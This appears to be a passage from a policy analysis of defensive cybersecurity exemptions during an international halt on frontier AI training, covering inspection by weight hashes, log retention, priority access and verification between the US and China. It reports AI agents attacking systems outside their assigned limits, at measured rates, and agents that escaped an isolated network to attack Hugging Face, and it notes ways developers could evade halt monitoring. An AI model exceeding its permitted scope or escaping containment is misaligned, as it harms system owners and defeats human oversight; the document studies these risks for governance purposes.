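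| What do developers log? | The user, model version, amount of computation and declared target, with the full record stored separately | The full record may contain unpatched flaws |
| How do inspectors tell inference from training? | They compare the weights in use with a fingerprint taken when the halt began | A developer could use the model's answers to train another model elsewhere |
| When does priority access end? | After six months unless the authority renews it and publishes its reasons, or sooner if public models catch up | The authority may renew it out of habit |

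The tests have to be public for more than one country to rely on them. The NSA's classified tests may suit the American programme, but a Chinese inspector could not check which models they covered. Publishing the method would let developers tune their models to the tests, so inspectors would also need some tasks that nobody had seen.

The rules would have to limit the total further training of each model as well as the size of each run. Scher and colleagues propose thresholds under which runs below 10^22 arithmetic operations need no approval. If a halt agreement treated each round of further training as a new run, a developer could do 100 rounds just under that limit and use almost 10^24 operations without approval. Inspectors would also have to consider what the training does. Training an agent to stay within its limits is easier to justify than training it to write better exploits. But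 GPT-6 Cyber improved at both, and an inspector might have to accept or refuse such a model as a whole.

An inspector watching the chips would find it hard to tell inference from training, because a model in reinforcement learning spends much of the run attempting tasks, which is inference. The inspector could instead check a fingerprint, or hash, which is a short number calculated from all the weights. In practice, the hash changes if even one weight does, so if it still matches after a month, nobody has trained that copy. The inspector must still be sure that the copy they checked is the one in use, and must also check any small set of extra weights the developer has added alongside the original.

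Keeping logs longer makes misuse easier to trace but gives thieves more to steal. Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for Fable so that it could investigate jailbreaks. But a flaw can easily stay open for 15 weeks, and if someone exploited it in the tenth week, a 30-day log would no longer show who had found it. Keeping the full record until users have installed the patch would solve that problem. Inspectors could work mostly from the totals and open the full record only when they suspected misuse.

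Priority access also needs an end date because a halt might be open-ended. Scher and colleagues think the halt they propose could last for decades. If everyone complied, temporary priority for a few organisations could become permanent. Each renewal should therefore depend on how many fixes defenders have installed, and the authority should have to explain why the public still can't have the model.

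### The model that triggered the halt

The hardest question is whether to let defenders use the model that caused the halt. It may be the best tool available for finding flaws, but it is also the model the other parties will most want to switch off.

OpenAI treated its most worrying models in different ways. Early evidence about Astra helped cause the August pause (OpenAI), but about two weeks after announcing the pause, the company began releasing Astra with the strongest cyber functions restricted. It later gave selected customers access to GPT-6 Cyber as well. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it needed more time to meet safety standards, and gave up training the model behind the September incident.

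Whether restricted release makes sense depends on the source of the danger. Vetting users can help if the worry is that criminals would use the model to write exploits, but it does little about a model that attacks systems nobody asked it to attack. OpenAI's stated reason for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra could cover either problem. A halt agreement would have to require the developer to disclose which problem it found and let outside evaluators test the claim.

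Even rare misbehaviour matters when many people use a model. Suppose 2,000 organisations each run one task a day that tempts an agent to attack something outside its limits. At the rates OpenAI measured without special instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber would go outside its limits about 110 times a day, and GPT-6 Cyber once or twice. Most real tasks offer less temptation than OpenAI's tests, so the real rates should be lower, but defenders run far more than one task a day. An authority could reasonably allow a model with the lower rate on closed test systems but not let it run unattended on a live network.

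The case for serving the model that triggered the halt is strongest when some developers keep training, because defenders need to find the flaws before those developers catch up. If everyone has stopped, flaws that only this model can find are less urgent until shortly before training resumes. A halt agreement could keep the model offline at first, then let defenders use it to search for flaws in the last months of the halt, leaving enough time to install the fixes.

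There are good reasons to refuse defenders access during a halt. Every new account gives a thief another way in, and a developer that can sell the model during a halt has less reason to avoid triggering one. Other countries may doubt that the halt is serious if the most dangerous model is still running. These objections are weaker against a sealed service, in which a small team runs the model on a closed network and sends maintainers only the findings and draft patches. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a supposedly isolated network, and a sealed service would collect thousands of unpatched flaws in one place. It would be safest to limit the search for flaws to a short list of important software whose maintainers have time to make the repairs.

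The rule for triggering a halt also has to state how much evidence is enough. Anthropic argued in June that if one narrow jailbreak were grounds for recalling a model, almost no developer could release anything new. It was defending its own product, but its point applies to any halt that starts automatically. The agreement should specify the test, give the developer a few days to respond, and state what happens to defenders' access in the meantime.

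### Defensive exemptions between rival states

A government that protects networks usually employs people who know how to attack them, sometimes in the same agency. The NSA director decides which models the American framework covers, and many experts attribute the exploit behind WannaCry to the NSA. Three days after setting up that framework, Trump issued a memorandum ordering the military and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models faster. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the memorandum, introduces the two directives together. A Chinese official could easily conclude that an exemption for American defenders would also give American attackers access to the models.

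Developers' own programmes give rivals similar grounds for suspicion. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how NATO uses OpenAI's models to protect allied networks, processing up to 300 billion tokens a month. OpenAI also supported Crossed Swords, a 2026 exercise in which participants used Daybreak to build and run AI agents for "cyber operations". The exercise may have trained defenders well, but outsiders cannot confirm that the same agents won't later be used to attack a foreign network.

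American officials would have the same doubts about a Chinese exemption. Each side might prefer a halt in which both use their models only for defence. But if either suspects the other of preparing attacks, it has a reason to prepare its own, and its preparations then confirm the other's fears. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. Chip monitoring does not resolve it, because the same kind of inference can produce a patch or an exploit.

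A treaty could exempt only civilian defenders, such as hospitals and national response teams, and exclude military and intelligence agencies. This rule would be simple to write, but the United States would have to change its June memorandum, and a civilian agency could still pass its findings to an intelligence service. Generals on both sides would probably object, because military networks also need protection.

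The countries could instead give each side's defenders the same amount of computation. This would limit the size of any hidden attack programme, and nobody would have to reveal what they are working on. However, the side with better models could do more with the same computation, so China might demand access to American models or a larger allowance. The United States seems unlikely to agree, since even its proposed standards group for defensive AI would exclude companies based in China (MeriTalk).

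A stronger check would require defenders to report every flaw they find to the software's maintainer. Attack programmes depend on keeping flaws secret, so an honest defender loses little by reporting them. Inspectors could pick confirmed flaws at random from the sealed logs and ask whether each maintainer had received a report. If a state hides a share h of its findings and the inspectors check n of them, their chance of catching at least one hidden flaw is

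1 − (1 − h)^n

If one finding in ten is hidden and inspectors check 20, they have about an 88% chance of catching at least one hidden finding. This check works only if the logs are complete, and a state could run a stolen or open-weight model on unregistered chips without leaving a record. Each hidden flaw that inspectors open also gives a foreign government something it could use.

Both sides could also drop the exemption and give their defenders the same restricted models as the public. Defenders would still have open-weight models. When American AI services blocked Hugging Face's investigation in July, its staff ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days (Ondrejka). But open-weight models are not good enough to find the hardest new flaws, so dropping the exemption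 to reassure a rival state would give up most of the defenders' lead over criminals.

A joint search would most realistically start with open-source software that both countries use, such as Linux. Each side can already read the code, so the search would expose few secrets, and the maintainers could receive every finding at the same time as the two governments. Until the fixes were installed, though, both governments would know how to attack the unpatched systems. They could reduce that risk by sending the findings only to the maintainers and receiving just a count of them until the fixes were released. Power grids and other private systems would need separate national programmes, because neither government is likely to show the other where its grid is weak.
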